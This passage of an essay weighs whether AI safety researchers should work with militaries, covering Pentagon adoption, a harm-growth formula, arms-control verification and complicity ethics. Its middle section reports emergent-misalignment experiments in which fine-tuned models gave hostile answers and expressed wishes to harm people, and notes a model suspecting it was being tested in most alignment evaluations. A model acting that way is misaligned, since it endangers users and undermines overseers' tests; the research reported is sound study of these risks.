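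DARPA may behave differently from the rest of the Pentagon, because its job is to fund research that may take years to produce results. AE Studio has also found some official interest in GRAM, a method it developed with Anthropic for confining dangerous knowledge to a part of a model that people can switch on or off. AE Studio says a Pentagon marketplace has rated GRAM "Awardable", which makes it eligible for a contract. GRAM also shows how hard it is to separate safety from military power, because a supplier could sell the public a model with its knowledge of cyberattacks switched off and sell an army the same model with that knowledge switched on.

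### Keeping democracies ahead

Amodei writes of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". The rivalry with China he has in mind is real. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. The analysis showed China testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, target detection and deepfake disinformation. A democracy whose military AI is much worse than its rival's could lose a war or give in to threats to avoid one.

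That is a good reason for some people to work on military AI, but it doesn't establish how much of a lead is enough. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) points out that the United States has two oceans, thousands of nuclear weapons and a bigger military budget than China and Russia combined. This point is convincing in the essay's argument against surveillance of Americans, but oceans give less protection to Taiwan or Estonia.

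Democracies can also misuse what they are given. One reply to Hubinger cited a covert American campaign that spread distrust of vaccines in the Philippines. Another predicted that working with the Pentagon would wear down Silicon Valley's reluctance to build such tools, and that companies there would eventually sell surveillance software to dictators.

When either the United States or China improves its AI, the other has more reason to hurry. In July 2026, AE Studio argued in a Wall Street Journal article that winning the AI race and making AI safe are the same problem. If so, every advance in safety also increases military power, which is what opponents of helping militaries fear. Chinese generals would notice the increase in power and have little reason to be reassured by the safety.

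EFF offered a partial solution in 2018, when it advised militaries to fund research on making AI predictable and to publish the results, even though rivals would read them. EFF argued that in peacetime the United States gains nothing if a Russian autonomous weapon reacts strangely to a situation its designers didn't foresee. Publishing makes sense for research that prevents accidents but not for research that helps a missile find its target, so a researcher can learn something about a project by asking whether the Pentagon would let its rivals read the results.

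### When a safer tool does more harm

Making a tool safer can increase the total harm it does if people then use it much more. If safety work cuts the expected harm per use by a fraction *s*, and armed forces respond by increasing their use by a fraction *g*, total expected harm becomes (1 − *s*)(1 + *g*) times what it was. It falls only if *g* is less than *s*/(1 − *s*).

| Cut in harm per use (*s*) | Growth in use that cancels it (*g*) |
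|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 95% | 1,900% |

If safety work makes each use 30% less harmful, total harm still rises once use grows by more than 43%. Military use of AI has recently grown by much more than that. The number of people using Maven roughly doubled in early 2026, so harm per use would have had to halve to offset the growth. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil went from 80,000 daily users in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026, which would require a cut of about 95%. The 1.5 million figure looks too high, since a Pentagon official said in September that about half a million people used the portal nearly every day. Most use of GenAI.mil is also office work.

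These increases don't show that safety work backfired, because the formula counts only the growth that safety work causes. Maven grew during a war, and GenAI.mil grew while Hegseth was pressing everyone to use AI. If an army is going to double its use regardless, cutting harm per use by 30% makes total harm 30% lower than it would otherwise have been. Hegseth's strategy is therefore evidence against both the hope that the Pentagon will pay for reliability before it buys and the fear that safety work will persuade it to use more AI. That fear is better founded for a military that is holding back because its systems make too many mistakes.

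The formula also leaves out the benefits of use. An AI system that shoots down missiles aimed at a city saves lives every time it works, so using it more may be good even if total harm rises. Some new uses also replace older methods. If an army uses AI in 100 strikes that each do one unit of harm, and safety work cuts the harm per strike by 30%, and the army then increases its AI strikes to 200, harm from AI strikes rises from 100 units to 140. But total harm doesn't rise if at least 40 of the additional strikes replace strikes by older methods that would each have done one unit of harm.

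Other omissions make the formula too optimistic. It assumes new uses are as dangerous as old ones, but CNAS expects organizations to want to give models more data and authority as the models improve. An average also doesn't show the risk of rare disasters. A tool might reduce mistaken strikes every year and still make a war between nuclear powers slightly more likely, but the formula would reflect only the reduction in strikes until that war began.

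### Models trained for military work

Several people who replied to Hubinger and Amodei worried about alignment itself. One expected that, all else equal, models trained to kill people would cause more alignment problems. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found some experimental support for this worry. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a narrow task) to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes expressed a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

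In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) raise the possibility that a defense ministry could accidentally cause emergent misalignment while training a model to refuse less. They repeated the experiment of training models on insecure code, using GPT-4o and 12 open models, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. In one test, the models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone they trusted betrayed them. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

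The problem was less common than the original experiment suggested. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs. Those that did usually learned the coding task first and became misaligned later. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill.

The results are more reassuring for a small model on a drone than for a frontier model in a headquarters, because the two consistently affected models were among the largest. Stopping training early also works only if developers can detect when the misalignment begins. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes earlier research in which, after some common remedies, general tests no longer detected the problem, but the model still misbehaved on prompts that resembled its training, which might be the prompts that matter most for a military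 model.

None of these experiments trained a model on military tasks. *Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* came closer, with a small test based on Anthropic's two limits. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, on 3,000 examples each. After training on answers that strongly disregarded privacy, the model gave misaligned answers 11.25% of the time, compared with 0.25% before. A milder set of privacy examples had no effect, and training on rash independent action produced no misaligned answers.

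The researchers conclude that training a model for mass surveillance could make it less trustworthy everywhere. Their experiment is suggestive, but it didn't test weapons, and its training examples were bad advice to ordinary users, which is quite different from sorting phone records for an intelligence agency.

Another reason to expect trouble, according to CNAS, is that companies train public models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while national security work can require secrecy, deception and force. A military model has to use these when authorized without becoming more likely to use them elsewhere. People in intelligence agencies mostly manage this, but CNAS found little research on whether models can.

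The Pentagon plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder, which makes the question more urgent. Safety researchers could study the risks of this training without joining the work, by training an open model on made-up targeting tasks, testing it on unrelated questions, and publishing the results.

### Work that adds least to the power to attack

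Some kinds of military AI safety work help an army attack much more than others. The table ranks five kinds of work, starting with the one that helps least.

| Kind of work | Example | How it could still help an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying arms control | Checking that people approve each launch | Inspectors may learn a rival's weak points |
| Independent testing | Measuring how often software mistakes civilians for fighters | Developers fix the faults, and the army strikes more |
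| Defensive security | Repairing flaws in military networks | The same flaws may exist in a rival's networks |
| Decision support | Ranking possible targets | Commanders can strike more targets per day |
| Weapons | Steering an attack drone | It does so directly |

FAS's *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon continually test its AI against clear standards, so that systems stay within their intended use. Such testing restrains a military if the testers can report bad results to someone with the power to stop the system, but testers who report only to the developer are closer to being part of the development team.

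Testing may also be the hardest safety work to do without cooperating with militaries. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80% of some alignment evaluations, up from less than 10% for the previous version. To see how a model would behave in real use, testers may need a convincing copy of a military network, and outsiders can't build one without the military's help.

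Defensive security can quickly become offense, because a government that learns of a software flaw can have it repaired or keep it secret for an attack. EFF wanted governments to choose repair more often. Decision support is the broadest category. Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026) describes software that helps pilots diagnose problems and respond to emergencies in flight. This software helps keep pilots alive, which adds a little to an air force's power, but much less than software that finds targets to bomb.

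EFF advised armed forces to use AI for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity, and to keep it out of the "kill chain", the steps from finding and choosing a target to firing on it. It also warned against leaving people to make choices shaped by an algorithm's recommendations, which fairly describes how officers use Maven.

Some of EFF's reasons are weaker now. It worried about image recognition that could mistake a specially painted turtle for a rifle, and AI has improved enormously since then, although enemies will keep looking for ways to fool it. Its concern that rival automated systems could trigger each other applies however accurate each system is. The line is a usable rule for a researcher choosing between jobs, though it isn't perfectly clear, since an army that repairs its aircraft faster can fly more bombing missions.

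The place of alignment research like the kind AICRAFT paid for in the ranking depends on who can read the results. One person interested in the project asked who would own the results and what it would take to publish them. If anyone can read them, the research can also make consumer products and rival armies' AI safer. If only the Pentagon can, the research contributes to one side's weapons, even if the science is basic.

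### The case for researchers in arms control

Verification comes first in the ranking because it could simultaneously limit several countries' power to attack. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research center, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in it. Cold War treaties worked partly because inspectors had something to measure. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can show that an AI model won't escalate a crisis, and diplomats don't have the technical expertise to develop one.

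Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work out which parts of a military AI system, such as its training data or its logs, countries could open to inspection without giving away secrets. They also propose monitoring the computing power used for military AI and studying how rivals' systems could cooperate. They suggest that a country should insist on its enemies keeping humans in charge, because it can distrust those humans and still prefer them to machines that pursue military goals without compassion. That gives the United States and China a selfish reason to keep the promise about human involvement that Trump says he and Xi made, if either could check on the other.

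Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the obstacles to AI arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no formal verification system after decades of talks. Private companies do much of the biological research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI, and software is harder to see than a laboratory and changes faster. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. A country that opens its AI systems to inspectors may also show an enemy how to defeat them. Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information without agreeing to any limits.

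They propose monitoring computing power only for military AI, to spare civilian companies the burden, but the Pentagon buys models that those companies have already trained for the public. The monitoring would therefore miss the largest training runs. It would also miss small models that steer drones, because they need little computing power.

Researchers might get further with narrower questions, such as whether a person approved a particular launch. They could design a log that nobody can secretly alter, and that lets an inspector confirm the approval without learning the target or how the model works. Researchers can't make governments agree to use it, but a government that doesn't want an agreement could no longer say that checking is impossible.

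## Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Suppose a safety researcher knew that joining a targeting project would halve its mistaken strikes and would not lead the army to strike more often. If only results matter, the researcher should join. Many people would still refuse, because they don't want to help kill anyone, however carefully the army does it. They may be right if helping with a wrong is itself wrong, even when the help makes the outcome better.

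### What makes someone complicit

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In English and American criminal law, an accomplice must help or encourage the crime and have a guilty state of mind about it. Lawyers disagree about which state of mind is enough, as Bazargan-Forward explains in *Complicity* (2017). In 1938 the American judge Learned Hand required an accomplice to want the crime to succeed, while others think it is enough to know that the help will make the crime possible. Hardly any AI researcher wants a missile to hit a school, so almost none would count as accomplices under Hand's standard, but more would if knowledge were enough.

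Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a matter of degree. A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula for a helper's blame:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*R* is the helper's responsibility, which depends on whether they acted voluntarily, knew about the contribution and knew that the act was wrong. *B* is how bad the wrong is. *C* is the size of the contribution, including how essential it was, how close it came to the harm and whether the helper could undo it. *S* is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose.

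A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to a robbery, but *R* is zero, so the teller deserves no blame. A helper who doesn't share the robbers' purpose can still be blameworthy, because the first half of the formula doesn't include *S*. If an army does nothing wrong in carrying out a strike, *B* is zero and there is no wrongful purpose to share, so someone who helps with the strike is not complicit.

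Lepora, who has worked for Doctors Without Borders, and Goodin wrote about humanitarian aid, where an agency may have to supply a warlord to reach starving people. They think this can be the right choice, but that the agency should still admit it is contributing to a wrong instead of pointing to its good intentions. On this view, the good a researcher does can outweigh the case against taking part, but the researcher is still responsible for contributing to a wrong.

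### Three researchers

In a hypothetical case, an army uses a targeting model recklessly and kills a family in a car. One researcher tuned the model to rank vehicles, another tested it for errors, and a third had published a general alignment method that the supplier used. The table gives each researcher invented scores from 0 to 1. It sets the badness of the wrong at 1 and assumes that none of them shared a wrongful purpose, so blame is *R* × *C*.

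| Researcher | Responsibility (*R*) | Contribution (*C*) | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned the targeting model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Tested it for errors | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Published an alignment method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

Nobody can really measure these things, and other scores would be reasonable. The researcher who tuned the model scores high because the work was close to the strike and its use was obvious. That score should fall if the researcher had good reason to think people would check every target carefully.

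The tester wanted to prevent this kind of strike. But the test report may have helped the model get approved, and the tester probably knows the model's error rate better than anyone. A tester who finds that one flag in ten is wrong, watches the army use the model anyway and keeps approving new versions can't claim not to have known the risk. The formula leaves out the deaths that the tester prevented, which count separately in deciding whether the job was worth taking.

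The researcher who published the alignment method is like the scientist in the summary who improves a face recognition algorithm. That scientist contributes to later abuses but may not deserve blame for them. An alignment method also has many civilian uses, and the researcher can't know about one particular car. The researcher would be more responsible if an army had paid for the method and said how it planned to use it.

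Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack when they take a direct part in the fighting. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) discusses Red Cross guidance from 2009 that treats scientific research and weapons design as indirect participation, so all three researchers would normally keep their protection. A lookout in an ambush, by contrast, participates directly, even if the ambush would have worked without one. These rules determine only whom an enemy may attack, not whether taking part is wrong.

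### Helpers who make no difference

A project with hundreds of engineers might turn out the same without any one of them. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who asks criminals for donations to hire an assassin. Hundreds contribute, and he raises far more than he needs, so the murder would have happened even if any one donor had given nothing. Each donor still seems responsible for the murder.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for the wrongs they intentionally take part in, whatever difference they make individually. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* applies this to the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945. An airman whose own bombs changed nothing still has reasons for regret and self-examination that someone at home in Iowa doesn't. Lawson (2013) would extend the principle to everyone who knowingly participates. But *Complicity and Causality* (Gardner, 2007)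 argues that a person can be an accomplice only by influencing what the main wrongdoer does, and so making a difference.

If Kutz is right, a researcher can't excuse taking part in a wrong by saying that someone else would have done the work. The assassination fund example supports his view, because otherwise a big enough group could pay for a murder and no donor would be to blame. But the donors all wanted the murder, whereas a researcher who joins an army to reduce its mistakes intends to take part in the army's work, and whether that work is wrong depends on the war and how the army fights it.

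### AI researchers as "implicated subjects"

In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) use a broader idea than complicity, the "implicated subject". They borrow the term from the scholar Michael Rothberg, who uses it for people who contribute to or benefit from an unjust system without controlling it or directly harming anyone. They say the term is meant to prompt reflection and action, not guilt.

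They argue that AI research and the military have developed together. The Pentagon has paid for AI research since the 1960s. Big technology companies, which now sell to armies, contribute about a quarter of the papers at AI conferences. Researchers get grants, high salaries, travel and status from this arrangement, while other people suffer from the weapons.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia urge researchers to refuse military funding and collaboration when they can, and to seek money from civilian agencies, professional societies, foundations or crowdfunding instead. They think even basic research for an army makes the relationship seem normal and helps knowledge and staff move into weapons work. They say researchers who can't avoid military money should examine how their work serves military agendas and look for ways to "sabotage them through collective direct action". They recognize that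 an international student risks more by protesting than a tenured professor.

They openly say they believe that killing a person is a profound and irreparable harm. Someone can agree and still think that killing an invader is sometimes necessary, and they don't argue against that view. Their idea also barely distinguishes between the three researchers, since all of them contribute to the same field and benefit from it. It gives people in AI a good reason to care what armies do with their results, but little help in deciding which jobs to turn down.

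The advice about sabotage needs limits. A strike or a public refusal to continue a project happens openly, so an army can respond to it. Secretly weakening a targeting model could kill the civilians the researcher wants to protect.

### Basic research as moral shelter

Some scientists accept military money only for basic research, which seeks general knowledge rather than a particular application. AICRAFT's defenders relied on this distinction. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) argue in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* that the distinction lets scientists avoid moral questions while making them part of the military's plans.

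They began with 46,175 calls for research proposals from the US government's grants database. They kept only the Defense Department calls that were PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They made the collection searchable, grouped calls with nearly identical titles to follow programs from year to year, and used software to sort passages into 40 topics. Then they chose documents to read closely.

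The 2024 funding call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a program for university professors, asks in bold type for "blue sky" research. It defines basic research as having no specific application in mind, but requires the work to relate to "long-term national security needs". The program also aims to train students for the defense workforce. An Army funding call for historically Black colleges suggests that research on lidar, which maps surroundings with lasers, could support "field artillery targeting". Other calls combine basic and applied research, with little apparent distinction between them.

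Universities can also define non-weapons research broadly. Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the Defense Department, counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had put no weapons on it.

Widder and colleagues think that scientists' promises helped shape what the military wanted, which then shaped what scientists offered to study. In funding calls from 2017 and 2018, the military criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. A few years later, after deep learning had succeeded elsewhere, calls treated its military use as inevitable. They still listed serious faults, but now as reasons to fund more research.

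Widder and colleagues cite fewer than 40 of the documents and describe their analysis as indicative rather than a survey. A call shows what officials hoped to get, but not who won the money, what the winners discovered or whether any army used their findings. Widder and colleagues didn't interview scientists, so the claim about moral shelter is an interpretation of the calls.

Their evidence is much better on what scientists could have known. A scientist who answers a call that mentions artillery targeting can hardly say later that the military use was unforeseeable. That makes the scientist more responsible, though their contribution to any particular strike may still be tiny.

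Military money does not always serve violence. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, Horgan cites a 1968 grant from the agency now called DARPA to Gene Sharp, a political scientist who studied nonviolent resistance. Sharp's books reportedly inspired movements that brought down governments in Serbia, Tunisia and Egypt. When a contractor later wanted ideas for countering terrorism, Horgan proposed spreading Sharp's writings, but the contractor rejected the idea as "too political".

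### The duty to help with defense

The best reason to take part is that some wars are just. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and 141 countries condemned it in a UN vote the next month. Ukraine's supporters argue that it is justified in killing invading soldiers because nothing else will stop them from conquering its people. If they are right, an engineer who helps a Ukrainian drone distinguish a tank from an ambulance is not complicit in wrongdoing, as long as Ukraine also fights lawfully. If governments have a duty to protect people from attack, they need armies, and somebody has to make those armies' weapons safe.

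Strict pacifists reject this argument because they believe all killing in war is wrong. Their position is consistent, but it applies to rifles as much as to AI, and it requires accepting that Ukraine might be conquered. It also doesn't settle what the tester should do. Some American conscientious objectors in the Second World War served as unarmed medics, while others refused even that because it would help the army fight. Pacifists could likewise disagree about whether it is acceptable to test a targeting model for errors.

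People who live under an army's protection may also owe something in return. Few people know how to find out why a model mistakes civilians for fighters, so those who do have an unusual way to contribute. Refusing looks unfair if they would still want the army to shoot down missiles aimed at their own city. This objection doesn't apply to a pacifist who would give up that protection. Other researchers can reply that they don't owe this particular work, since they already pay taxes and could repay the rest through arms control or independent testing. The argument shows that researchers need a reason to refuse, but not that all of them must help.

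Refusing military work can also leave it to people with fewer scruples. Gardner describes kidnappers who will torture a hundred people unless their captive tortures one. Some philosophers think the captive should give special weight to not being a torturer. Gardner sympathizes with those who say that everyone has equal reason to prevent wrongs, whoever commits them, and that it is self-indulgent to care more about avoiding one's own. But he adds that people can usually prevent their own wrongs more easily than other people's.

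The kidnappers' captive knows what will happen either way. A researcher who joins an unjust war to moderate it can be fairly sure of helping the war effort but can only hope to restrain anyone. The case for abstaining gets stronger as the benefit gets less certain.

### Refusing some wars and some uses

Most people who aren't pacifists would help some armies in some wars and refuse to help others. This position fits the idea of complicity best, because a helper is complicit only if the army does wrong. But software that a researcher approved for one war can be used in another. American officers have reportedly used Maven to pass Ukraine the locations of Russian equipment, and US forces later used it in Iran. An engineer who improved Maven to help Ukraine would have had no say over its use in Iran.

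In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), the philosopher John Forge argued that engineers have a duty not to provide the means to harm, though he allowed for exceptions. By 2014 he had concluded that weapons research is unjustified, because its designs last and nobody can know who will use them. *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, an article in Philosophy Now, discusses the designer of the AK-47 rifle, who could no longer control how people used it. He said he didn't worry when they used it for national liberation or defense, but was distressed when it killed peaceful people.

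Forge's argument is weaker for some AI than for rifles. An army needs updates to a targeting model, so a researcher who objects to a new war can stop providing them. But the army keeps the old version, and the methods spread to other developers. *The Real Costs of War* also concedes that many readers will still think designing a weapon for a just war is justified, whatever happens later. They have a point, since Ukraine could lose its independence if its engineers waited until they were certain how their weapons would be used in wars 50 years from now.

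Researchers can also refuse certain uses instead of certain wars. Many respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguished between uses in this way. 58% strongly opposed others' work on lethal autonomous weapons, but the figure was only 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for logistics.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner recounts an earlier email to Google's leaders saying that working with lawful administrations of either party was no problem. Turner drafted contract terms that would have ruled out untargeted profiling and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed missile defense.

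Turner also argues that even if democracies must have military AI to keep Ukraine from falling, a company can supply the acceptable uses and refuse the rest. Turner is right that a just cause doesn't require a company to supply every use. But a company that limits uses can still help an unjust war, because an invading army also needs missile defense to protect the bases from which it attacks.

### Whether scientists have special duties

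If scientists have a stricter duty than other citizens to avoid harm, they might have to refuse military work even when a war is just. A comparable rule in medicine is the American Medical Association's ban on members taking part in executions. The ban is meant to keep medicine separate from killing, even though less skilled people then carry out the executions and the prisoner may suffer more.

The comparison only partly works, because an invading army is a threat and a prisoner strapped to a table is not. Patients also need to trust that their doctor will never execute them, and chatbot users have no such relationship with the scientist who aligned the chatbot. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist whom Horgan discusses, thinks it is acceptable for the United States to defend itself and seek advantages over its enemies, but that scientists should openly debate the weapons their work makes possible.

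That seems closer to the duty that expertise creates. Researchers who know how a model fails should look into how armies will use it and warn people who can't judge the danger themselves. Many leading physicists did something similar during the Cold War, according to Bridger's *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*. They used their influence on policy to press for arms control, an effort that led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

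Scientists can also take on a special duty by making a promise. In 2018 Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean signed a pledge not to participate in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. After Google's Pentagon agreement, Turner thought the signers should explain how staying at Google fit the pledge, say they no longer held it, or quit. Dean had left Google by August 2026, though nothing public shows the agreement was the reason. A signer could argue that supplying a general model doesn't count as supporting weapons. But breaking a promise needs more justification than declining to make one, even if staying would do some good.

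### When researchers can't see how their work is used

A researcher might agree to help only on certain conditions, such as no autonomous attacks and no use outside a particular war. If the work is secret, the researcher may never learn whether the army kept to those conditions. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, helpers bear no responsibility if they neither knew nor should have known about their contribution. Counting what they should have known keeps people from avoiding responsibility by arranging not to know. Courts similarly treat deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge.

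Turner applies the same reasoning to employees of a company that accepts unrestricted classified use, writing that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility". That is fair to executives who accepted those terms but less fair to junior researchers who had no part in the agreement. Those researchers can still ask about it and leave.

Researchers who can't see how their work is used don't always have a reason to refuse it. Most of the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in the Second World War didn't know how commanders used the messages they deciphered. They had good reason to trust the cause, and the work needed secrecy to succeed. Researchers in a similar position today need reason to trust both the cause and the institution. GAO found unfinished safeguards at the Pentagon, which makes the institution harder to trust.

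Conditions are more useful if somebody can check them. Turner's 25-page proposal included audits that respected military secrecy and a review body led by Google's chief scientist. Executives could have overruled the review body, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would have disclosed this. Google didn't adopt the proposal, and Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused such terms. An inspector with a security clearance could also tell researchers, without revealing the operation, whether an army had broken a condition.

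Even this would help some of the three researchers more than others. The one who published the alignment method can't impose conditions on people who have already read it. The one who tuned the targeting model depends on every later decision about a strike, and an inspector's brief answer wouldn't describe most of them. The tester can ask for something narrower, a record of what the army changed after each test, and can stop working if the army ignores the results. Meeting these conditions wouldn't make it right to help with an unjust war, because an army can obey all of them while it invades its neighbor.
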